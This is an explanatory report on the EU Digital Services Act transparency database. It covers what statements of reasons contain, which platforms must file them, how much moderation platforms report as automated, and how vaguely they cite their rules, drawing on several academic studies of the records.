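# What mandated transparency data shows about automated content moderation

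## What EU law makes platforms disclose about moderation decisions

Content moderation is deciding what an online service will take down, hide, label or leave alone. It covers posts, videos, product listings, adverts, reviews and whole accounts. Large services do much of this with software, which applies their written rules to far more material than any staff could read.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires platforms in the EU to explain each moderation restriction to the user concerned and send a copy of the explanation to a public database, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened in September 2023. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, contrast this with earlier disclosures, which gave totals over six months or more and very little about individual decisions. Many of the new records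 are wrong or incomplete, and even a complete and accurate record can contain only the information that the law and the database's design provide for.

### From a post to a public record

A social network's own software may pick out a video, or the platform may receive a notice, which is a report that the content is illegal. Notices can come from other users or from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has appointed for their expertise and whose notices take priority. If the platform restricts the video without a notice or an order from an authority, the restriction is an own-initiative action.

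A platform can remove a video, block access to it, show it to fewer people, limit it to adults or attach a label. It can also cut off the user's payments or suspend the account. Under the Digital Services Act, the ground for any of these measures must be either that the content is illegal or that it breaks the platform's terms and conditions.

Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons. According to Kaushal and colleagues, the statement must at a minimum specify the restriction, its territory and duration, and the facts behind it, including whether a notice prompted the restriction. It must disclose any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision. It must also cite the law or contract clause, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

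Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send the decision and the statement to the Commission's Transparency Database "without undue delay". Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list the dates when the user created the content, the platform moderated it and the database registered the statement. The communication delay is the time between the platform's decision and the filing of the statement.

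The public copy contains less information than the one the user receives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that platforms must remove personal data, and that the database excludes the moderated content. It also leaves out the ways to contest a decision, because they matter only to the user.

### What a statement contains

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, written for platforms that file by software, lists every field and gives an example statement. The table below restates the example in plain words.

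| Field | Value in the specimen | Mandatory or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Access to content disabled; payments terminated; service totally suspended; account suspended | At least one of the four kinds |
| Ground | Breaks the terms and conditions | Mandatory |
| Clause and explanation | Placeholder text | Mandatory for the ground chosen |
| Also illegal? | Yes | Optional |
| Category | Cyber violence against women | Mandatory |
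| Keyword (a finer label) | None | Optional |
| Content type | Video, audio, synthetic media | Mandatory |
| Language | English | Optional |
| Countries covered | Portugal, Spain, Germany | Mandatory |
| Date of posting | 8 August 2023 | Mandatory |
| Start of restriction | 8 August 2023 | Mandatory |
| End of restriction | 8 August 2023, for payments only | Optional; blank means indefinite |
| Facts and circumstances | Placeholder text | Mandatory |
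| Source | Trusted flagger | Mandatory |
| Automated detection | No | Mandatory |
| Automated decision | Partially | Mandatory |
| Platform's reference | TK421 | Mandatory |
| Product code | 0123456789123 | Optional |

The example is invented, and its payment ban ends on the day it starts, but it gives a fair idea of what an outsider can see. A reader would learn that a trusted flagger reported a video, that software did not detect it, and that software had some part in the decision. The reader would learn what the video showed and which words of the rule it broke only if the platform included those details in the free-text fields.

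Platforms must fill in two fields about automation in every statement they file. The field for automated detection takes yes or no, and the field for automated decision takes fully, partially or not automated. Kaushal and colleagues reviewed the documentation in January 2024 and counted 33 fields: eight that were always mandatory, eleven that were mandatory under certain conditions, eight that were optional and six whose status was unclear. The only free-text field that was always mandatory was the one for facts and circumstances. They concluded that the design leaves platforms a relatively high level of discretion.

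No field identifies the moderated content. The platform's reference must be unique within that platform, but it is an arbitrary string that means nothing to outsiders. The database gives each statement its own number, but this doesn't identify the post. The optional "content identifier" field accepts only an EAN-13 code, the number under a product's barcode. That may help to trace a dangerous toy across marketplaces, but it is no use for a video or a comment. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) describes the records as metadata that nobody can tie directly to specific content or users. Outsiders can therefore count decisions and read the reasons for them, but cannot check from the database alone whether any decision was right.

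### The new labels of July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Commission changed the database's categories and keywords to match a new template for platforms' periodic reports. It added categories for consumer information infringements, cyber violence, cyber violence against women, and notices that do not specify the type of illegal content. It dropped "non-consensual behaviour" and "pornography or sexualized content", and replaced "scope of platform service" with "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It also merged the separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign information manipulation into one.

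The new template places adult sexual material and nudity under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The European Commission did not convert older statements to the new labels, so a chart of the old pornography category stops at the end of June 2025, and some of any later rise in "other violation" will come from relabelling. The Commission's list of changes does not include the two automation fields, so their permitted values, at least, did not change.

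### Who must file

Article 17 applies to every hosting service, including cloud storage and web hosting. The duty to file in the database applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' material to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. A cloud company that locks a customer's folder must explain the decision to the customer but doesn't have to file it in the database.

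Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from filing unless the Commission has designated their service as a very large online platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU defines micro and small enterprises as those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Very large platforms had to file from the database's first day, and other non-exempt platforms had to start on 17 February 2024.

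Article 17 does not require a statement for bulk spam ("deceptive high-volume commercial content"), for removals that an authority has ordered under Article 9, or when the platform has no electronic contact details for the user. The spam exemption probably hides a good deal of platforms' most heavily automated work. A larger gap is that decisions to leave content up produce no statement, even when they are wrong, because they are not restrictions.

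On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services as platforms, and ChatGPT as a search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Reddit declared 57.2 million monthly EU users, and Roblox declared 46.6 million, just above the threshold for designation (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

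The designations do not change who must file statements. Reddit and Roblox already had to file them as online platforms. ChatGPT's designation does not create this duty, because Article 24(5) applies to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI would have to file only if some part of ChatGPT separately counted as an online platform. By January 2027, all three services must meet the extra duties of very large services, including audits, access for researchers and more frequent reports.

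### How many statements, and for how long

By 20 January 2024, less than four months after it opened, the database held 2.8 billion statements, according to Kaushal and colleagues. They analysed ten days of November 2023, when platforms filed more than 131 million statements. Google Shopping, which lists products from many shops, filed 52.2% of these, followed by TikTok with 17.1%, Amazon with 10.8% and Facebook with 9.8%. X, formerly Twitter, filed 0.03%.

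The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* now counts only statements from the previous 180 days. In early September 2026 it showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms, or about 21 million a day. Most of these probably concern product listings rather than speech, so an average over the whole database mostly describes how platforms police listings. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630.27 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that social media supplies about a sixth of the records.

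Each statement stays publicly searchable for 180 days under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024). The daily files, which hold every statement filed on a given day, can be downloaded for 540 days before the Commission moves them to internal storage. Summary statistics remain on a public dashboard for five years. Under the 540-day limit, the files available in December 2026 go back only to about mid-June 2025, so almost everything that platforms filed under the old labels can no longer be downloaded. Researchers who want to compare individual decisions from before and after the July 2025 change need copies saved before the files were taken down.

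### Reports and other duties

Each statement covers a single decision, while the Act's transparency reports give totals and include information that no statement contains. Article 15 requires most intermediary services, again excepting micro and small companies, to report once a year on official orders, notices, own-initiative actions, complaints and automated tools, with indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 24 adds disputes taken to outside bodies and suspensions of repeat offenders. Article 42 requires very large services to report every six months, and very large platforms must also break down their moderation staff and accuracy indicators by official EU language.

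At first each company chose its own layout, which made reports hard to compare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) imposed a common template. Very large services first had to use it for reports covering July to December 2025, which were due by the end of February 2026. Smaller services have their first full year under the template in 2026. Reports must stay public for at least five years, and a company that corrects one has to mark the new version, explain the change and keep the old version public.

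The template has two parts, a set of machine-readable tables with a common layout and a free-text section. The tables cover orders by country, notices by category, own-initiative actions by category and type of restriction, complaints and their outcomes, and automation and accuracy. A company leaves blank any row that does not apply to it. Very large platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each language, and all very large services must report how many users they have in each country. In the free-text section, the company describes its tools, their purpose and safeguards, and how it measured their errors.

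Some of the template's instructions are strict. Sub-categories must add up to their category, and a company may use "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" only where nothing else fits. If its terms prohibit bullying and it removes a post for bullying, it has to count the removal under cyber violence. Even so, "other violation" was the most reported category in September 2026 in the database, which uses the same categories. The template is looser about automation. It has one row for measures taken solely by automated means and another for measures taken without them, but none for partly automated measures, which have their own value in the database. In the table of own-initiative actions, one column's heading refers to *detection* "with solely automated means", but its instruction describes *measures taken* solely by such means, so a company could reasonably report either of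 two quite different numbers.

Several other duties produce evidence about the same decisions. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Its next report's totals include any decisions it reverses. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Article 37 requires very large services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that these services do not publish, and the European Commission says researchers may be able to use it to get the content behind a statement. The Commission can also investigate very large services. It can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

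### Precision, recall and accuracy

The template requires three measures of how well automated tools perform, and they differ enough to mislead readers. In an invented example, software checks 1,000 posts against a rule that 50 of them break, and it removes 40 posts.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 30 | 10 |
| **Left up** | 20 | 940 |

Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rule (30 out of 40, or 75%). Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software removed (30 out of 50, or 60%). Accuracy is the share of all decisions to remove or leave up that were right (970 out of 1,000, or 97%).

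The 97% accuracy figure is the least informative, even though it sounds the best. Most posts on most platforms break no rule, so a tool that removed nothing would still score 95% in this example, with a recall of zero. A platform can usually raise its precision by removing only the clearest violations, but its recall will then fall because it will miss more of the others.

For all three measures, somebody must establish which posts broke the rule, normally by having people review a sample. Precision needs only a sample of removals. Recall and accuracy also need a sample of what stayed up, and where violations are rare, that sample must be large to contain enough of them. In its instructions, the European Commission nevertheless requests all three "for automatically removed content", although removals alone are enough only for precision. It requires separate rows for each moderation system,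 such as each classifier (a program that sorts content into permitted and prohibited). Companies must also describe their method and justify their choice of indicator. Because methods can differ, two companies can both report a recall of 0.9 but have measured different things.

The database is not enough to settle the matter because it covers only the top row of the table. It contains 40 statements for the 40 removals but does not show which removals belong to the 30 and which to the 10.

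## Counts from the database: how much enforcement is reported as automated

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's database showed that 43% of the previous 180 days' decisions were fully automated. This single figure combines decisions about product listings with decisions about comments under videos, and it does not count decisions that platforms called "partially" automated as automated. In data from the database's first 100 days, the automated share of decisions by large social networks can be 3% or 91%, depending on whether the sample includes TikTok and whether "partially" automated decisions count.

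### Four studies of the first months

Most of the detailed counts use statements from late 2023 and January 2024. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) covers two months of statements from eight large social networks: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) covers the same eight for 100 days, and *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) covers them for four months. Kaushal and colleagues chose a much shorter period so that they could include marketplaces, app stores and other services.

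| Study | Statements | Period | Platforms | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 156 million | 25 September to 25 November 2023 | Eight social networks | Automation by platform, type of content and category |
| Kaushal and colleagues | 131 million | 19 to 28 November 2023 | All very large platforms then filing | Legal requirements against actual entries, including free text |
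| Trujillo and colleagues | 353 million | 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024 | Same eight networks | Each platform separately, then against its own report |
| Papaevangelou and Votta | 439 million | 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024 | Same eight networks | Automation, speed and countries covered |

The three studies of social networks start on the same day and largely count the same records, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All four studies describe what platforms reported about three years ago.

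### What each platform reported

In the 100-day data, the eight networks' reports covered almost the full range of the two automation fields. In 92% of its statements, TikTok reported that software both found the content and made the decision. Facebook and Instagram almost always reported automated detection followed by a partially automated decision, and never reported a fully automated decision. X reported no automation at all.

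The table below lists the most common entries that Trujillo and colleagues found in 2023. The last column gives the number of statements they counted for the second half of 2025 in their later study. "Human detection" means the platform answered "no" in the field for automated detection.

| Platform | Statements, first 100 days | Most common entries on automation, 2023 | Statements, July to December 2025 |
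|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 million | 92% automated detection, fully automated decision | 169.3 million |
| Facebook | 79.1 million | 99% automated detection, partially automated decision | 184.1 million |
| Pinterest | 60.3 million | 98% human detection, partially automated decision | 169.1 million |
| YouTube | 19.3 million | 51% automated detection, human decision; 28% fully automated; 16% no automation | 51.9 million |
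| Instagram | 8.1 million | 93% automated detection, partially automated decision | 53.2 million |
| Snapchat | 1.1 million | 74% no automation | 2.5 million |
| X | 0.5 million | 100% no automation | 0.2 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 million | 64% automated detection, human decision | 0.2 million |

Trujillo and colleagues built an automation index to compare the platforms on one scale. They scored each of the two fields from 0 to 1, according to how often a platform reported automation there, and averaged the two scores. A platform that always reported automated detection and fully automated decisions would score 1. TikTok's score was high, the scores for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and LinkedIn were substantial, Pinterest's was modest, and Snapchat's and X's were low.

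Any such index must assign a value to "partially", and the choice is a judgement. If a partially automated decision counts as half, Facebook scores about 0.75 and Pinterest about 0.25. The two companies described nearly all their decisions the same way, so the gap comes from the detection field.

The paper also compares automation with the number of statements per logged-in user. The correlation was 0.9 for automated decisions and 0.3 for automated detection, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. This fits the idea that platforms restrict more when software makes the decision as well as finding the content. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only eight platforms and TikTok is an outlier, with 1.36 statements per user compared with 0.49 for Pinterest, the next highest.

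Two years later the entries had hardly changed. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported 91% of its statements as fully automated, while Pinterest reported human detection with a partially automated decision for 99% of its statements. X again reported almost no automation, and Facebook and Instagram again reported no fully automated decisions. The companies' moderation may have been that stable, but the entries would look the same if each company had decided in 2023 how to fill in the two fields and never revisited the decision.

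The companies' transparency reports contradict several of these shares, and some entries are hard to believe on their own. X, which reported no automation in 2023, also dated every decision to the day the user posted the content. YouTube dated about 732,000 decisions to 5 October 2023, against a median of 113,000 a day. Almost all of them disabled adverts and were reported as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues considered implausible. YouTube also recorded more than 1.25 million decisions on each of three days in mid-December, most of them reported as detected automatically and decided by a human. Those four days account for at least 23% of YouTube's statements for the period, so its percentages in the table partly reflect a few unexplained bursts.

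LinkedIn's entries are easier to believe. It reported automated decisions in only 21% of its statements, and the number of statements fell sharply at weekends and over the holiday season, as one would expect if people made most of the decisions. But LinkedIn's users are also mostly active on working days, so the pattern does not prove that the entries are right.

### How TikTok sets the average

Adding up the 100-day data for all eight networks gives 175.4 million fully automated decisions, or 50% of the 353.1 million. TikTok accounts for 170.0 million of these (92% of its statements) and YouTube for 5.4 million (28%). Including partially automated decisions from Facebook (78.3 million), Pinterest (59.1 million) and Instagram (7.5 million) raises the total to 320.3 million, or 91%. Both percentages are slightly low because they count only each platform's most common entries.

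Without TikTok, 168.3 million statements remain, and YouTube's 5.4 million fully automated decisions are 3% of them. The claim that software makes half of the decisions on social media therefore depends on TikTok's data. Excluding TikTok lowers the share of decisions that are at least partially automated only from 91% to 89%, but both figures depend heavily on what Facebook and Pinterest mean by "partially".

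Drolsbach and Pröllochs reported different pooled figures: 60.67% fully automated, 31.48% partially automated and 7.74% not automated. They studied the same platforms over an overlapping period, but TikTok made up 64% of their sample, compared with 52% of the 100-day sample. TikTok's share was larger partly because they excluded content posted before 25 August 2023. About 70% of the decisions by Pinterest and YouTube concerned content more than 30 days old, so the cut-off removed many of their statements and few of TikTok's, which mostly dealt with content posted the same day. The cut-off was reasonable, but it raised the apparent level of automation by increasing TikTok's share.

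The same two researchers used a logistic regression to find out which decisions were most likely to be fully automated. This is a statistical model that estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while the others stay fixed. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In simplified notation, with *p* for the probability that a decision was fully automated, the model was:

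log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + detection + type of content + category + delay + platform + month

The model compared fully automated decisions with those that were partially automated or not automated. It accounted for the time between posting and moderation, and gave each platform and each month its own baseline. The odds of a fully automated decision were 32 times as high with automated detection as without it. Compared with content that the platform had labelled "other", the odds were 1,159 times as high for text, about three times as high for images, and about a third lower for video.

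Trujillo and colleagues objected that this model mixes platforms with very different practices and that TikTok dominates it. Giving each platform its own baseline does not resolve this. Facebook, Instagram and X reported no fully automated decisions, so the outcome never varies on those platforms, and with separate baselines their statements have no influence on the other estimates. TikTok supplied about 85% of the remaining statements. It also supplied roughly 57 million of the sample's 61 million statements about text, so the figure of 1,159 mostly describes how TikTok handles text. For a question about how platforms in general behave, the sample size is eight platforms, so the estimate is less precise than 156 million statements make it look.

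By late 2025 TikTok's share of the eight networks' statements had dropped from 52% to 27%. It filed about 0.9 million statements a day, half its 2023 rate, while Facebook, Pinterest and Instagram all filed more than before. TikTok reported 91% of its statements as fully automated, which came to 154 million, or 24% of the eight networks' total. Even if YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn had reported all their decisions as fully automated, the fully automated share across all eight networks would have been only about a third. A chart of that combined share would therefore show a steep fall from 50% in 2023, although the share TikTok reported for itself had fallen by only one percentage point.

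### Marketplaces and the newest figures

Even in the first 100 days, the eight social networks filed less than a quarter of all statements. Trujillo and colleagues put the total for all platforms at 1.49 billion. Google Shopping filed 67.8% of these, while Zalando, a fashion retailer, filed nine.

Google Shopping's decisions are mostly routine, such as rejecting a product image because the seller put promotional text over it. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping, Google Maps and the marketplace AliExpress, like TikTok, reported fully automated decisions in most or all of their statements. Booking.com, like LinkedIn and X, reported no fully automated decisions. Marketplaces and social media therefore both include platforms with very high and very low rates of reported automation.

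In the ten-day sample, when software had not found the content, partially automated decisions were more common than either fully automated or human ones. Much of this probably reflects Pinterest rather than a general pattern, since Pinterest filed far more statements than most of the other platforms that relied on human detection, and nearly all of its decisions were partially automated.

If Google Shopping reported every decision as fully automated in the first 100 days, it and TikTok would have brought the fully automated share of the whole database to about 79%. The comparable figure in September 2026 was 43%. These figures are not enough to conclude that automation declined, because 16 very large platforms filed statements in the first period and 367 platforms were active in the second. A change in how many statements Google Shopping files, or in how it fills in one field, could also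 move the overall share by tens of percentage points.

Most of the 367 platforms hardly affect the figure, because the 60 that file most supply about 99.97% of all statements. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that compiles monthly totals with the Commission's own software, covers only those 60 and advises users to select a platform before adding anything up. TikTok, which dominated the early studies, would supply only about 4% of the 2026 total if it still filed at its late-2025 rate. The front page does not divide the other 57% of decisions into partially automated and human ones, so it does not show how often software took part.

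### The same restriction in every country

To find out whether platforms moderate differently across Europe, Papaevangelou and Votta used the field that lists the countries covered. In 99.13% of the 439 million statements, the restriction covered the whole EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. (About half of the statements left out Iceland, which the researchers still treated as uniform.)

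The remaining 0.87% is about four million decisions. Germany had the most restrictions that applied in only one country, with 588,000, followed by France with 432,000 and Italy with 323,000. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported enough variation between countries for closer study.

On TikTok and YouTube, decisions for a single country more often began with human detection, and they took longer. TikTok's median delay between posting and restriction was more than 30 days for decisions limited to France. YouTube's median exceeded 100 days in some cases. Country-specific decisions also involve different kinds of cases, so these delays don't show that automation makes moderation faster or more uniform. They more often start with a complaint from outside the platform, and on YouTube most such complaints concern intellectual property. A copyright claim against an old video will involve a long delay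 and a country-specific restriction whether a person or an automated system handles it. The comparison excludes X because it reported every decision as manual and made on the same day.

Enforcement looks somewhat less uniform across countries when marketplaces are included. Kaushal and colleagues found that 72.68% of statements covered the whole European Economic Area and another 16.34% covered the whole EU, 89% in total. National product law may explain part of the difference, because nearly 5% of the statements in which Amazon cited a breach of its terms referred to Germany's packaging law.

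Restricting posts uniformly across countries does not mean that platforms moderate equally well in all of them. The country field records where users can no longer see a post, which may have little to do with where its author lives or the post's language. None of the eight social networks filled in the optional language field, so Papaevangelou and Votta could not test whether software handles Dutch or Finnish differently from English. The count also omits removals ordered by national authorities, which are the most likely to apply in only one country.

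### What a count cannot show

The database records only restrictions, so it can show what share of restrictions were automated but not what share of all posts software judged. Suppose that software checks a million posts and removes 9,000, and that moderators then remove another 1,000. The platform files 10,000 statements, 90% of them marked "fully automated". Software judged all million posts, but the 990,000 that stayed up are not in the database. For the same reason, a low count may mean that users rarely break the rules or that the platform rarely enforces them. Drolsbach and Pröllochs calculated that TikTok restricted content more than 350 times as often per user as X, and they noted that they could not tell from the data which explanation applied.

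The statements also count equally, even though some report more serious decisions than others. In the first 100 days, 57% of Facebook's statements reported suspending or closing an account, whereas more than half of TikTok's concerned text. Comparing Facebook's 99% with TikTok's 92% therefore partly means comparing decisions about accounts with decisions about short pieces of writing.

People can still do a lot of moderation on a platform with a high automated share. The 8% of TikTok's early statements that were not reported as fully automated came to almost 15 million, nearly 400 times LinkedIn's total. TikTok also had the most moderators of the eight networks, with 5,827, in the 2023 company reports that Papaevangelou and Votta collected. Companies count moderators in different ways, so the ranking is approximate. Much of the moderators' work may produce no statement, for instance when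 they review a post and leave it up.

The least informative term is "partially", which the European Commission's technical page does not define. It could mean that software removes a post and a moderator checks it later, that software suggests a decision and a moderator approves it with one click, or that a moderator studies one image carefully before software removes every copy. The last may be what happens at Pinterest, which reported 1,963 moderators in 2023. If they had found everything in the company's statements themselves, each would have had to find about 300 violations a day, including weekends.

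Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people check the accuracy of its automated tools, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest that this may be why it never reports a decision as fully automated. They disagree that such checks make a decision less than fully automated, because nobody intervenes when the software removes the post. Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements in the second half of 2025, 38% of the total for the eight networks, so a stricter definition could greatly raise the fully automated share without any change in how Meta moderates. In their later study, Trujillo and colleagues asked the Commission for explicit definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation.

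Counts of statements also don't show whether the decisions were right. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), but a statement has no field for recording a later reversal.

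## Close reading of the records: which rule was enforced

Readers of a platform's statements can see how it applies its rules only if the platform names the rule and explains what in the content broke it. Platforms usually name a rule, though often vaguely, but they seldom explain what broke it.

### From a platform's rule to a database entry

Each platform writes its own rules, but all of them report their decisions on the same form. When Pinterest removes an image under its rule on adult content, it has to match that rule to a category from the European Commission's list, and it may add a second category and some keywords. The list had 14 categories in 2023 and now has 17. Platforms therefore have to fit long rulebooks into a few categories, and two platforms with the same rule can choose different ones.

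Nearly all early statements cited the platform's terms rather than the law. Kaushal and colleagues put the share at 99.8% across all very large platforms, and Trujillo and colleagues found more than 99% for every large social network except X, which reported all its restricted items as illegal. Platforms have a practical reason to prefer their terms, which are easier to cite than laws that differ between member states (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*).

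A post can break both the law and the platform's terms, and the form has an optional field for such cases. Of the eight networks, only Snapchat used it, in 12.2% of its statements. For the other platforms that cited their terms, the statements cannot show how much of the restricted content was also illegal. Yet *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) tests the database against three purposes, one of which is monitoring the spread of illegal content.

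Even when platforms reported that content was illegal, they often named no law. In the field for the legal ground, X mostly entered labels such as "NsfwAdultContent" (47%) and "NsfwViolenceGore" (25%), which look like names from its own software. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms of service. Google Maps was clearer, giving defamation as the ground in 99.9% of its statements reporting illegal content. YouTube sometimes named a particular country's law, such as France's law on hate speech.

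The 99.8% figure covers only the ground cited in the statements, which is a separate field from the category. Ranucci and colleagues treat it as the share of statements in a catch-all category, but Pinterest could cite its terms as the ground and still choose the specific category for self-harm.

### Categories that overlap

In 2023, five of the eight networks used "scope of platform service" more than any other category. This category covered nudity, age limits, geographical and language requirements, and prohibited goods and services. A reader who saw only this label could not tell whether the platform had removed a nude image, an advert for a banned product or a comment in the wrong language.

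Trujillo and colleagues point out that a platform could report a sexual image as "pornography or sexualized content" or as "scope of platform service", which had its own keyword for nudity. If the image seemed to show a child, "protection of minors" would also fit. Two platforms that report different categories may therefore have removed different things, or the same thing under different labels. The researchers suspected that all eight networks mainly restrict adult content, because each one's most common category could include nudity, but too few statements had keywords to confirm this.

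The table below shows what the eight networks entered in the first 100 days, according to Trujillo and colleagues.

| Platform | Most common category | Statements with a keyword | Type of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Scope of platform service | None | More than 55% "other", all accounts |
| Instagram | Scope of platform service | None | More than 55% "other", all accounts |
| LinkedIn | Scope of platform service | None | 100% "other" |
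| TikTok | Scope of platform service | None | 56% text, 34% video |
| YouTube | Scope of platform service | 83%, all of them "other" | 94% "other", mostly adverts |
| Pinterest | Pornography or sexualized content | 88%, mostly adult sexual material | 100% "other" |
| X | Pornography or sexualized content | 100%, of which 49% adult sexual material and 43% "other" | 99.8% synthetic media |
| Snapchat | No single one: the two above, and scams and fraud | 11%, mostly sexual abuse material | More than half video |

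YouTube explained its keyword by saying it had not yet finished mapping its rules to the database's labels. X used 17 different keywords, more than any other network, but its second most common was "other", which it described only as a policy violation. Platforms could also add a second category to handle overlaps, but only Pinterest and X did, in fewer than 0.04% of their statements.

The July 2025 revision put adult sexual material and nudity in one category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". That category now mixes them with keywords for age-specific restrictions and goods that a platform does not allow, which Ranucci and colleagues observe overlap with "protection of minors" and "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products". Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so both labels would be true, and the researchers conclude that platforms have no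 rule for choosing between them. The template for periodic reports makes the "other violation" category a last resort, but it was still the most common category in September 2026.

### Types of content and the missing account

The database's documentation gives AI-generated content as an example of synthetic media. X's reporting software probably filled in the same value each time, because X's entries, taken literally, would mean that it restricted almost no ordinary posts in late 2023. The field accepts several values at once, so X could also have reported whether the supposedly synthetic items were text, images or video.

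LinkedIn and Pinterest entered "other" instead of translating any of their own content types into the database's. Snapchat filed some posts as "other" and described them as multimedia, although platforms should select every type that applies, according to the documentation.

Facebook and Instagram had a better reason for choosing "other", because the original form had no option for accounts. More than half of their decisions suspended or closed an account, and for these they chose "other" and identified the item as an account in the free-text label. Each platform worded these labels differently, and Trujillo and colleagues could not reliably separate accounts from groups.

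The missing value also makes the dates hard to interpret, because a single field holds either the date of a post or the date the user registered the account. If a platform suspends a ten-year-old account over a post from the day before, the statement can look as though the platform took ten years to notice a violation. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) still list the lack of a proper way to record account actions among the database's problems.

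### Whether the categories fit the rules

Platforms can fairly argue that some of the vagueness comes from the form, which has to serve Amazon, Wikipedia and TikTok alike. The Commission consulted on a draft in mid-2023, and 48 organisations and individuals took part, including representatives of six very large platforms. The platforms then had only a few months to adapt their systems.

Ranucci and colleagues tested the argument by comparing the categories with the platforms' written rules. In July 2026 they collected 447 English policy documents from 31 very large platforms and search engines and split them into passages of up to 8,000 characters. They had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, decide which of the 17 categories each passage matched and quote the supporting words for each match.

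The model made 6,225 matches. It chose "other violation" 1,330 times (21.4%), more often than any other category, and often alongside a specific one, including 352 times with scams. Among matches to specific categories, unsafe products made up 20.5% for marketplaces and 0.4% for adult sites. Wikipedia's rules matched only two of the 14 specific categories. The researchers argue that platforms' heavy use of "other violation" may partly result from the list's design, because a model with no compliance costs or legal risk also chose it often.

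The model's matches are weak evidence for this. One of the researchers, who has no legal training, labelled 75 passages by hand to check the model. Its accuracy of 94% means little, because only 3.8% of the possible passage-category pairs were real matches. Its precision was 30% and its recall was 43%. Precision was 12% for "other violation", so most of the 1,330 matches may be wrong. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge these limits and give more weight to the wording of the list.

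That wording supports their argument. Fourteen of the categories name a kind of harmful or illegal content, but platforms also have rules about verifying sellers and about who may open an account. A marketplace that suspends a seller over missing paperwork has no specific category to choose. This excuses some use of the catch-all but does not explain why platforms write so little in the free-text fields, where they can describe any rule.

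### What platforms write in their own words

Platforms can write up to 5,000 characters in the field for facts and circumstances. In November 2023, Google Shopping entered the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it takes into account, such as product data and the merchant's history. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed an own-initiative investigation. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence about an account. Kaushal and colleagues, who collected these texts, question whether such templates meet the Act's requirement that statements be clear and specific.

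The field that names the clause was more useful on some platforms than on others. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms every time. Amazon cited the same section of its seller agreement in 72.7% of its statements about breaches of terms. Google Shopping named narrow rules, and a seller who read "promotional overlay on image" (37%) would probably know what to change. TikTok named a policy in most cases, most often harassment and bullying (32.9%), but in 26.1% it cited only its Community Guidelines as a whole. Across all platforms, the optional field for a link to the relevant law or terms was empty 99.9% of the time.

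Only AliExpress gave reasons specific to the individual product, such as the seller having selected the wrong brand name, although it wrote most of them in Chinese.

*Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Esser and Spanakis, 2025) found the same repetition in a much larger collection of about 1.2 billion statements from TikTok. In the field that explains why the content broke the terms, one text about harassment and trolling accounted for more than 36% of the statements, and the ten most common texts accounted for more than 85%. Repetition alone does not make an explanation bad, since many people break the same rule in the same way, but a text that fits hundreds of millions of posts cannot identify which words or images in a particular post were the problem.

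### Linking statements to written rules

Some researchers have tried to find the clause that a vague statement refers to with software. In 2024 Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues had several language models work together to retrieve relevant sections of a platform's terms and use them to explain its statements. Esser and Spanakis warn that this approach can be expensive and that one model's mistakes can carry over to the next. They compared simpler methods on TikTok's statements.

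To get correct answers to test against, Esser and Spanakis first divided five of TikTok's policy documents into 124 passages and picked 100 statements at random. Two legal research assistants, from a team of four, independently chose the best passage for each statement and rated how clear it was. The assistants agreed 68% of the time, but their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.243, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Esser and Spanakis attribute the low kappa mainly to vague statements and broad clauses, which often made several passages plausible.

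In 98% of the ratings, the assistants also found no clear information on how to contest the decision, but the public database omits such information by design.

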